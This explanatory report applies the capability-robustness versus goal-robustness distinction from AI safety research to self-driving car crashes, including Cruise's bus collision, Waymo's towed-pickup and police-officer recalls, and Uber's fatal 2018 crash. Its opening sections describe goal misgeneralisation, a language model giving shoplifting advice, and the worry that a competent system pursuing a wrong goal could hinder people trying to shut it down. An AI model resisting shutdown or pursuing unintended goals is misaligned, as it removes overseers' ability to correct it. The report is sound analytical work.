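# Capability robustness and goal robustness applied to self-driving car failures

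## The two kinds of failure, and how to look for them in a car

Capability robustness and goal robustness describe how a machine-learning system behaves in conditions unlike those of its training. A system has capability robustness if it stays competent in the new conditions, and goal robustness if it keeps pursuing the objective its developers intended. A system can lose its competence while still pursuing the intended objective, or it can competently pursue a different one.

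An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, as in a robotaxi. It learns much of its behaviour from recorded and simulated traffic, and it often meets conditions on the street that its training data lacked. When a car with an ADS hits something or breaks a traffic law, people usually ask what it failed to see. The distinction between capability robustness and goal robustness adds the question of whether the car had a good enough picture of the road but was following the wrong objective. Researchers developed the distinction with game-playing agents and hypothetical future systems in mind, so applying it to a crash takes some adapting.

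### Two axes instead of one

Engineers normally treat robustness as a single quantity, the amount by which performance drops when a system leaves familiar conditions. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed using two axes instead, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended objective. Training selects a system because it scores well on the training objective, so in familiar conditions it should act competently and bring about the wanted results. In unfamiliar conditions, it may score badly because it breaks, or because it competently achieves an objective other than the one that training rewarded. A single performance score is low in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The note came out of Mikulik's work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a report about learned systems that themselves search for ways to reach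 some objective.

Mikulik and his collaborators thought the competent failure was generally more dangerous. A system that keeps its skills could, if it is skilled enough, hinder people who try to shut it down, while a broken system could not. Langosco, Koch and colleagues argued similarly in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that an agent which capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", while an incompetent agent risks only accidents. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had earlier called the competent failure malign and the incompetent one benign.

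More robustness is not always an improvement, because extra competence helps only as far as the objective also holds up. Mikulik wrote that for some systems, one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to skilful pursuit of the wrong objective. Mikulik also admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes, and a reader of a related post by Hubinger, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, doubted that the axes can be clearly separated. That post uses "objective robustness" for what most people now call goal robustness. Langosco and colleagues likewise wrote of an "objective robustness failure" in an early version of their paper, but later changed the term to "goal misgeneralisation", partly to avoid confusion with a badly written reward.

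### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. Software generates new levels, so an agent cannot rely on memorised moves. Langosco and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for success) on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random places. The agents dodged and jumped as capably as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

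"Move right" is only one hypothesis about what the agent had learned. It might instead have learned to seek out the end wall. To check, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right and came out on the other side. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates how good a situation is, gave its highest values just short of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. So two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies, which are stand-in goals that go along with the true goal in training.

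A success rate alone would have hidden most of this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent was mostly bumping into coins as it moved right. Similarly, if the intended goal and a proxy would lead to the same action on nearly every trip, a car's tally of uneventful trips cannot show which of them the car is following.

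Langosco and colleagues reduced the goal failure in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, which made agents far more likely to go after it. The game can also produce capability failures. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues corrupted the agent's view by changing the contrast of the image, and presented the result as a capability failure because the agent could no longer use what it saw.

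A textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, also titled *Goal Misgeneralization*, covers all four combinations for this game. The agent may neither dodge obstacles nor seek the coin, seek the coin but keep falling into lava, dodge everything but ignore the coin, or dodge everything and collect it. The chapter calls the first two unworrying because an incompetent agent cannot do much damage. That holds for a game, but a car that loses its competence at speed can kill someone. The original argument's ranking of the two failures by danger is therefore much less secure for cars. Its point about remedies still holds, since better skills may do nothing to fix a car with the wrong objective.

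In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later explained how such proxies get through training. They considered the case where the proxy and the true goal call for different actions in a share α of training situations, and where training can end with any behaviour whose average score is within ε of the best possible. They proved that if α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere. In theory, a training method that seeks out the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score avoids this. In their experiments, existing versions of that method reduced the problem without always removing it. Driving seems prone to this failure, because "obey the traffic law" and "do as the surrounding traffic does" call for the same action almost all the time.

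In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek one coloured shape in a maze, then in most cases retrained them to seek another. They then tested the agents on pairs of objects that the agents had never encountered together. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would pick more often. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. The 8-by-8 mazes were much simpler than streets, but developers also train driving software in stages, so the result is a small reason to doubt that the last round of training determines the goal.

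### Three diagnoses where the theory has two

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the definition that travels best to other kinds of system. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when three things hold in the new situation:

- the system is able to achieve the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

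A system is "able" to do a task if people could tune it to do the task well more quickly than they could teach it from scratch. Its behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if an observer can view it as doing some task well, even if the system has no desire or inner representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues asked whether the behaviour earns little reward while looking more like goal pursuit than like a fixed routine. Shah and colleagues added the ability condition to exclude capability failures, in which a system goes astray because it cannot do what its makers intended.

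One agent showed both failures in experiments. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. It scored far worse than the stuck agent, which would have scored around zero.

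Goal failures include two different problems, so there are three possible diagnoses once capability failure is counted. Shah and colleagues separated the two goal problems with a scheme from earlier work at DeepMind, which distinguishes three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind. The design objective is what they build into the system, for instance its scoring function. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. If the design objective differs from the ideal one, the developers wrote or weighted it wrongly, and the system follows it faithfully. This is a misspecified objective. If the design objective was right but the system's behaviour departs from it, the system has learned a different goal that matched the training signal during training. This is goal misgeneralisation.

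Langosco and colleagues distinguished a misspecified objective from goal misgeneralisation by how the bad behaviour scores on the designers' own measure. It scores well if the objective was misspecified and poorly if the system has learned a different goal. Applying this test requires knowing the measure, and even insiders can be unsure. Shah and colleagues discussed InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its makers had trained it to be harmless. It may have learned "be informative" when the makers meant "be informative unless that does harm". But the makers had also told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, and if the raters rewarded harmful answers, the model did what it was trained to do. One of its creators guessed that the ratings had been noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

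In self-driving cars, a misspecified objective can be a priority error. The system ranks two legitimate aims in the wrong order when they conflict, such as keeping traffic moving and keeping clear of a hazard. If developers designed the ranking, they misspecified the objective, but if it emerged from training, the diagnosis depends on what the training rewarded.

### Where the objective sits in a driving system

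Driving software has three jobs. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates what other road users will do, and planning chooses the car's path. The boundaries between these jobs have blurred, as in the current design that the robotaxi company Waymo described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One network component combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and their attributes. A second, a vision-language model built with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate candidate paths for the car. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer then acts as a backstop by checking each proposed path against physical limits and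 traffic laws.

No single component of a self-driving car contains its whole goal. The most obvious part of the goal is the destination, which the rider sets. A car given the wrong address would drive competently to the wrong place, but few people worry about that kind of failure.

Most of what matters sits in the planner's costs and rules. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) gives a compact example, in which the planner looks for the path with the lowest total cost:

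$$C_{\text{total}} = w_1 C_{\text{smooth}} + w_2 C_{\text{reach}} + w_3 C_{\text{risk}} + w_4 C_{\text{collision}}$$

The first term penalises abrupt changes of speed, and the second penalises falling short of the target. The third multiplies the estimated danger of hidden areas, such as the space behind a parked van, by the square of the car's speed. The fourth grows as the car gets closer to visible obstacles. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ determine how the planner trades these terms off against each other. If $w_2$ is high enough, the car will squeeze past obstacles to make progress, even when it has located all of them correctly. The estimate of hidden danger is part of the same sum, but unlike the weights, it is a claim about the world that can be true or false.

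Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that weighs mobility, safety and comfort and adds explicit rules. It prefers paths below a maximum acceptable risk. If no valid path remains, it ignores comfort and mobility and considers only risk. This ranking of aims is part of the design, and a mistake in it can produce a priority error. They also pointed out that any car on a road must accept some risk of collision, because a car that accepted none would never move. A planner that takes a small risk to make progress is therefore working as intended, and the design can be wrong only in how much risk it accepts for that progress.

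A learned planner is the hardest part to inspect because its objective takes the form of habits. Waymo trains its driver partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties. Another model, the Critic, evaluates the driving for safety, legal compliance, smoothness and comfort. These scores are part of the design objective, but the habits the network formed under them could differ from it, and no engineer wrote those habits down. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned of the risks in competitors' growing reliance on single "end-to-end" systems, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo has an interest in saying so because it sells the alternative, but it's true that nobody can open a pure end-to-end system and look up the weight it gives to safety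 or comfort.

Learning can also go wrong when the weights are visible. Shah and colleagues describe a toy assistant that learns to book flights by fitting three weights, for price, stops and night travel, to a customer's past choices. She dislikes all three, but cares most about avoiding stops, so in both recorded choices she took a direct night flight that cost more than some alternative. Weights that favour expensive night flights fit those choices just as well as the true ones, and an assistant with those weights later books the worst flight on the list. A developer who fits a planner's weights to recordings of human driving faces the same ambiguity. Weights that an engineer sets by hand may be bad, but they cannot misgeneralise because they aren't learned from examples.

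### One decision, two errors

Geisslinger and colleagues define the risk of a collision as its probability times the harm it would do, and *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) likewise combines collision probability with severity. A very simple version of this calculation shows why the three diagnoses are easy to confuse.

Suppose a car detects an object in its lane. Braking carries a penalty of 1, for the delay, the discomfort and the chance of being hit from behind. Continuing carries a penalty of $p \times D$, where $p$ is the software's estimate of the probability that the object is solid and $D$ is the penalty it assigns to the damage from hitting a solid object. The planner picks the action with the lower penalty, so it brakes only if $pD$ exceeds 1. In each row below, the object is solid and the car should stop.

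| Damage cost $D$ | Believed chance $p$ | Cost of continuing | Action | Action if $p$ were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 | continues | brakes (100) |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.495 | continues | continues (0.5) |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | continues | brakes (1.5) |

The car in the first row gives collisions a sensible weight but wrongly believes that the object is a plastic bag or a puff of steam. The car in the second row is almost certain that the object is solid but treats hitting it as half as bad as braking. A bystander would see both cars drive into an obstacle without slowing down. However, the first car would brake if its $p$ rose above 0.01, while the second would need a $p$ above 2. Since no probability exceeds 1, better perception could never make the second car brake.

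The 0.5 may have come from a typing error, a deliberate but bad choice, or training data in which driving over things rarely mattered. In the first two cases, the objective is misspecified. The third is goal misgeneralisation if the training signal penalised such collisions properly and the car learned the low value anyway.

Geisslinger and colleagues call the probability mainly a technical matter and the harm, $D$, an ethical one, but their harm estimate relies heavily on physics. It uses the masses and speeds of both parties, the angle and area of impact, and coefficients from American crash data. The software can therefore set $D$ too low for two reasons. It may wrongly calculate that the object would crumple harmlessly, which is a factual error, or it may correctly predict the wreck and give it too little weight. The second car is an example of wrong valuation only in the latter case.

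### The corrected-belief test and the repair test

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a hypothetical agent that plans using a transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a reward model, which scores those predictions. Improving only the transition model should make capability failures rarer. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement can increase the harm, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

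In the braking example, $p$ belongs to the predicting half, and $D$, the value placed on damage, belongs to the scoring half. Suppose the designers gave animals a $D$ of 0.5 and vehicles a $D$ of 100, and the car's perception mistakes one dog in five for a vehicle. The car brakes for that dog and runs over the other four. With flawless perception, it would run over all five, so an engineer who blamed the failure on poor perception and fixed it would make the car more dangerous to dogs.

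The first question to ask about a failure is therefore whether the car would still have done the wrong thing if its picture of the world had been accurate. This is the corrected-belief test, and the last column of the table shows its results. If the car would have braked, it suffered a capability failure, but if it would have driven on despite being able to stop, something was wrong with its objective. The condition that the car was able to stop comes from Shah and colleagues' definition. It is needed because a car with an accurate picture and the right objective may still slide on black ice, or its planner may run out of time before it finds the safe path.

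If the car drives on even with a correct picture, that is strong evidence of a wrong objective, but if it brakes, the objective may still be wrong. In the table's third row, $D$ is 1.5, absurdly low for a solid object, yet the car would have stopped with a better $p$. Both numbers were off, and correcting either one would have prevented the crash. The test also uses the truth instead of an estimate the sensors could reasonably have supported. If only one in 200 objects with that appearance is solid, then 0.005 was a fair estimate, and driving on was a reasonable risk.

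The repair test is to check whether the developers' fix improved the car's knowledge or changed its priorities. Better training data for recognising an object improves its knowledge, while a higher penalty for damage, or a new rule forbidding some manoeuvre however much time it would save, changes its priorities. The evidence is often public. In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls a product must file a defect report, called a Part 573 report, with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and this report normally describes the remedy.

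A repair is weaker evidence than a rerun of the decision with corrected beliefs, because developers choose fixes for many reasons. The first car in the table, whose only fault was a wrong belief, would also have braked if someone had raised $D$ above 200. It would then brake for many plastic bags too, but a company in a hurry might accept that. A company might also patch a bad priority by teaching the car to recognise one specific situation. The repair shows what the developers found practical to change and suggests what they thought had gone wrong.

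The two tests distinguish capability failure from both a misspecified objective and goal misgeneralisation, which is the first thing to settle about any crash. They can't distinguish a misspecified objective from goal misgeneralisation. That requires knowing how the designers themselves scored the behaviour, which companies seldom publish, and it is disputed whether outsiders can infer a goal from behaviour at all. This report applies both tests to each of the cases that follow, from a car misjudging a bus to one running a red light.

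## Wrong predictions: an articulated bus, a towed pickup and a hidden police officer

In the simplest capability failure on the road, a self-driving car detects another vehicle but predicts its movement wrongly, then takes a path that would have been safe if the prediction had been right. Collisions in San Francisco in March 2023 and in Phoenix in December 2023 fit this description closely, so they are a useful baseline for judging harder cases. A similar-looking collision in May 2026 is harder to classify because it involved an order from a police officer.

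### The bus with a hidden front

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Chevrolet Bolt belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two rigid sections with a flexible joint between them. The car was going about 10 mph, Autoblog (2023) reported, and the collision injured nobody and moderately damaged the front of the car. Cruise's founder Kyle Vogt wrote in a blog post, quoted by CDLLife, that the bus had slowed and the car "was late to brake behind it".

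Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains the delay. The error could occur when the software first detected both sections of an articulated vehicle, and the vehicle then moved so that its rear section completely hid the front one. Finally, the vehicle had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds of the front going out of view. In this case, the bus was pulling out of a stop into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front section from the car. The software kept predicting that the front section was moving forward with the traffic, and inferred that the rear section would move with it.

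That inference was sound as far as it went. If the front of a bus keeps moving, the back has to follow, and a car behind it has no reason to brake. Only the premise was false. The joint also supports an inference in the other direction, since a rear section that is slowing down implies that the front is slowing too. The rear section was the part in view, yet Cruise wrote that the software could reach its wrong conclusion "even if the vehicle was decelerating". Either the software didn't register the slowing in time or it let the forecast for the hidden part override what it had registered. Cruise did not specify which, but both would be capability failures. (The Drive reported that the car could not "see" the rear section, which gets the filing backwards.)

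Such an error can cause a crash within seconds. Suppose, with made-up but realistic figures, that a car follows 8 metres behind a bus and both are moving at 4.5 metres per second, or 10 mph. The bus brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, and stops after 3 seconds and 6.75 metres, so the car has 14.75 metres to stop. With firm braking, at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 2.5 metres, so it can keep its speed for about 2.7 seconds before braking. If the false forecast lasts longer than that, the car hits the bus, however large a penalty its planner puts on collisions.

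The corrected-belief test usually requires some guesswork, but little is needed here because the car did brake, only too late. Its planner already put avoiding the bus ahead of making progress. With a correct forecast a few seconds earlier, the car would very probably have stopped in time.

The repair test supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. On 25 March, two days after the collision, Cruise installed new software on all 300 affected systems. In the section of the recall form on how the remedy differs from the recalled component, Cruise wrote only that the updated software "is a new release". According to The Drive, the update helped the software to recognise articulated vehicles, which would be an improvement in capability. The regulator's recall letter (NHTSA, 2023) also describes the defect purely as inaccurate prediction. However, both accounts depend on what Cruise reported,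 so they don't independently confirm its diagnosis.

A software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the collision, introduced the fault, and the recall covers no earlier version. Cruise did not identify the feature responsible, but the error depends on representing a bus as two linked sections, which is more sophisticated than treating it as a single moving box. A simpler system that tracked only the nearest surface might have braked sooner. Adding to a car's model of the world can evidently make the car less competent in rare situations, even if it helps in ordinary ones.

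### The pickup that two cars hit

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how two of its cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards while driving straight along the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that travel lane struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the pickup, which was still occupying more than one lane. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

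Because the pickup was facing backwards, its steerable front wheels were at the rear, and they were turned sharply to one side. A normal trailer swings into line behind the vehicle pulling it, but this pickup stayed at a constant angle, off to one side of the tow truck's path. Waymo wrote that in this configuration its software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle".

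Waymo did not describe the false prediction. Presumably the software expected the pickup to fall into line behind the tow truck, as towed vehicles nearly always do. If the pickup had done so, the lane ahead would have cleared as the car approached, and staying on course would have been reasonable. The tow truck's improper driving helps explain why the situation was unfamiliar, but it doesn't change the diagnosis.

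Alternatively, a planner that puts too much weight on progress might predict the pickup's path correctly and try to squeeze past anyway. Cruise reported that its car braked in the bus collision, which counts against this kind of explanation. Waymo's report contains no such detail about either of its cars, so the case for a capability failure depends more on Waymo's own analysis.

That analysis is believable because the defect was narrow. If the planner had undervalued collisions in general, its cars would probably have clipped vehicles in all sorts of positions. Waymo traced these two contacts specifically to the wheels being turned and the pickup being persistently out of line, and the affected software dated back to March 2022. A prediction error should cause failures that depend on how another vehicle moves, as these did.

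The second collision was close to an accidental replication of the first. Two cars made the same error with the same object, so a temporary sensor fault in one car is an unlikely explanation. But the repetition doesn't suggest that the cars were pursuing a wrong goal. A car that always makes the same false prediction will also behave the same way every time, as the agent with the wrong goal did in CoinRun.

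Waymo prepared an expedited update and installed it on all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. It discussed the collisions with NHTSA on five dates before filing the recall in February. The description of the remedy again mentions only a new software release. Waymo may have taught the system how such a pickup moves, or made the car stay farther from any strangely angled vehicle. The second fix would change the planner's behaviour without correcting the forecast. The repair test is therefore of little use here, and the evidence for a capability failure comes almost entirely from the description of the defect.

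### An order from an officer out of sight

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a second-hand summary of the company's filing for recall 26E087, describes a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled an approaching Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

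A Reuters report, relayed in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, supports the central part of this account. According to the report, the car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November 2026, along with a separate one about closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the company's whole driverless fleet.

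AutoSpies concluded that the car "apparently forgot" the officer's instruction, but this is one of two interpretations that fit the events.

On the first interpretation, the software stored the order as a property of an officer it could see. When traffic hid the officer, the software lost track of the officer and therefore of the order. It then represented the intersection as clear, with nobody controlling it, so moving off would be normal. This would be a memory failure, and so a capability failure.

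On the second interpretation, the software remembered everything that had happened but applied the wrong rule. A driver stopped by an officer should stay until an officer releases them. The car may have followed a narrower rule, to stay only while an officer is signalling it to stop. An officer who has halted one line of traffic often turns away to wave another through. Under the narrower rule, the car could go at that moment, even if it had correctly tracked the officer's position and earlier signals.

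Waymo could distinguish the two by rerunning the scene in simulation with small changes:

| Scene | If the software lost the order | If it followed the narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Officer goes out of view, as on 8 May | moves off | moves off |
| Officer goes out of view, but the software retains the officer and the earlier signal | stays | moves off |
| Officer stays in view but turns away without releasing the car | stays | moves off |

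The collision fits the first row, where both interpretations predict the same behaviour. Press accounts of the recall mention no reruns like those in the other two rows.

If the narrower rule was responsible and engineers wrote it, the objective was misspecified. The car may instead have learned the rule from examples in which officers stayed visible and kept signalling until they released the traffic. Both rules produce the same action in all such examples, so training could have left the narrower one in place, as in the proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. That would be goal misgeneralisation, provided the training signal rewarded waiting for release.

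The case also exposes a weakness in the corrected-belief test, because it isn't obvious whether "the order is still in force" belongs among the corrected beliefs. If it does, the car would presumably have stayed put on either interpretation, and both count as capability failures. But almost any badly designed rule would count as a capability failure if it could be treated as a false belief about what the law requires. The test works better if it corrects only beliefs about who was where and what they signalled, and leaves unchanged how the software turns signals into obligations. The narrower rule then counts as a fault in the objective.

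Some people will find this too strict. A learner driver who thinks a police order expires when the officer turns away has good intentions and is simply wrong about the law. We can say this because the learner also has a general aim of obeying the police, which the false belief serves badly. A driving system might represent such an aim separately from its rules about hand signals, or it might have only the rules. If it has only the rules, it has no better objective that the mistaken rule fails to serve.

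The collision and the disobedience also need separate diagnoses. The car moved into a space that appeared clear because a large obstruction hid another vehicle. If the software had detected that vehicle, the car would presumably have waited for it to pass, whatever rule it applied to the officer. It might then have set off against orders without hitting anything. The crash therefore involved a capability failure on either interpretation, but setting off against orders may not have.

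The two errors probably made each other worse. An officer standing in an intersection can often see traffic that a waiting driver can't, so an order to stop is also evidence of possible danger. Software that dropped the order would also have lost evidence that the car's apparently clear view might be wrong.

The known details of the repair don't settle the matter. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes an update to improve how the cars respond to manual commands, which could mean better memory or a better rule. The timing is slightly more informative. Waymo began installing the update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision. It had started installing its fix for the towed pickup within nine days, and Cruise had fixed its bus problem in two days. The longer delay might mean that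 Waymo had to change more than one faulty prediction, but the fleet was also about ten times larger, and testing may have taken longer.

Evidence from other encounters would help more, because a car following the narrower rule can be expected to disobey officers even when it can see them. CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026) reported that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, warned developers in July 2026 of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. But interference can also mean blocking a fire engine or driving into an emergency scene, so the warning alone isn't evidence for one interpretation over the other.

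Loss of memory is still the more likely explanation, because the car obeyed the order at first and the reports link its departure to losing sight of the officer. They mention no competing aim that might have outweighed the order. By contrast, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on cars that moved off too early from stopped school buses, refers to features designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles.

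If memory was the problem, the fix is more complicated than making the software remember hidden things for longer. Cruise's software kept using a forecast about the hidden front of a bus when it should have dropped it once the visible part slowed. But an officer's order should stay in force until the officer cancels it, no matter how long the officer is out of sight.

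## The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, 2018

The bus and pickup collisions injured nobody. Five years earlier, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car made a similar prediction error and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Even after the software detected the danger, a rule kept it from braking hard. The prediction error looks like a capability failure, but the rule is harder to classify.

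At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, outside a crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph. She died at the scene. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system (ADS). The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes, with a human operator behind the wheel. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), this was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car.

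### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was traveling close to the 45 mph speed limit in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was approaching from its left, so she had to cross the left-hand lane before reaching the car's lane. The software labeled an object "Other" when it could not identify it.

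| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the left lane and static, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
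| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The car slowed shortly before the crash because it was approaching a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to Herzberg.

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, a record of where it had been. The label determined the object's presumed goal, so the software normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It then used the history to refine the prediction. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new. If the new label was "other", the object had no presumed goal either, so the software assumed that it was standing still.

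Until 1.5 seconds before impact, all these predictions placed Herzberg outside the car's path. When the software classified her as static, it predicted that she would stay to the left, and when it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would travel alongside the car. Two positions a second apart would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane, but the software kept discarding her earlier positions.

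At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the lane. The software again treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, a step called action suppression, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software didn't alert her. If braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake up to the limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if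 braking hard would make the impact less severe.

The one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The car sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### The case for a capability failure

Several technical accounts of the crash point to the car's changing labels for Herzberg. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* emphasised that the car treated her as a new object each time the label changed. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls the crash a "Perceive–Act breakdown compounded by weak oversight".

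A gap in the software's model of pedestrians made the problem worse. The software could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it assigned no explicit goal, because Uber's design did not account for jaywalking. This gap alone might not have been fatal, since the software could still have predicted Herzberg's crossing from her measured velocity if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian. She died after three weaknesses combined: the software never identified her as a pedestrian, it lost her history each time it changed her label, and it did not account for people crossing there.

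Uber's software did not represent jaywalkers, although its staff knew about them. The company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber also trained operators on a closed course, using motorised dummies to stand in for these pedestrians.

Under the corrected-belief test, it is fairly clear that a correct prediction of Herzberg's path would have prevented the situation from becoming an emergency. According to the NTSB, the software changed its plan or began avoiding a hazard whenever an object's predicted path crossed the car's. Suppose it had predicted her path correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 88 metres away. A car doing 45 mph can stop in that distance with a steady deceleration of about 2.3 m/s², a third of Uber's limit. The one-second delay would never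 have started, because the situation would not have counted as an emergency.

A simulation by Uber seems to confirm this, but it is weaker evidence than the stopping distance, which shows that the old braking limits would have been enough to stop the car in time. With software from September 2018, the simulated car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows that this software combined better predictions with new braking rules and other changes, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of the better predictions.

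### What the braking rules cost

The answer is different if the correction comes late. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had already detected an object in the lane and correctly predicted a collision, yet the car did not brake. The software still classified Herzberg as a bicycle, but the braking rules that the NTSB described made no exception for pedestrians.

If the car had braked then, it might still have hit Herzberg, though much more slowly, or she might have walked clear. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts it about 22 metres from her at that moment. Tempe police found that it could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, but real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so it would have needed more distance than that.

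Volvo simulated the car's built-in automatic emergency braking, which was off during the test, and the results support this estimate. The simulations assumed ideal sensors and braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Besides the delay, the limits on deceleration and jerk were an obstacle. With jerk capped at 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s², longer than the time left. Even if the car had begun braking at once, within both limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph.

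The rules also interacted badly. An emergency was defined as a situation too severe for braking within the limits, and another second at nearly full speed would normally make it worse. The car could therefore brake up to its limits only if the hazard eased during that second, for instance because a pedestrian stepped back. If she kept walking into its path, the car would slow down only gently.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms. Experimental software often detects hazards that don't exist, and a car that reacts to all of them will make needless extreme manoeuvres, which can be dangerous. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not attribute these to hard braking, but needless hard stops would add to the risk of rear-end crashes.

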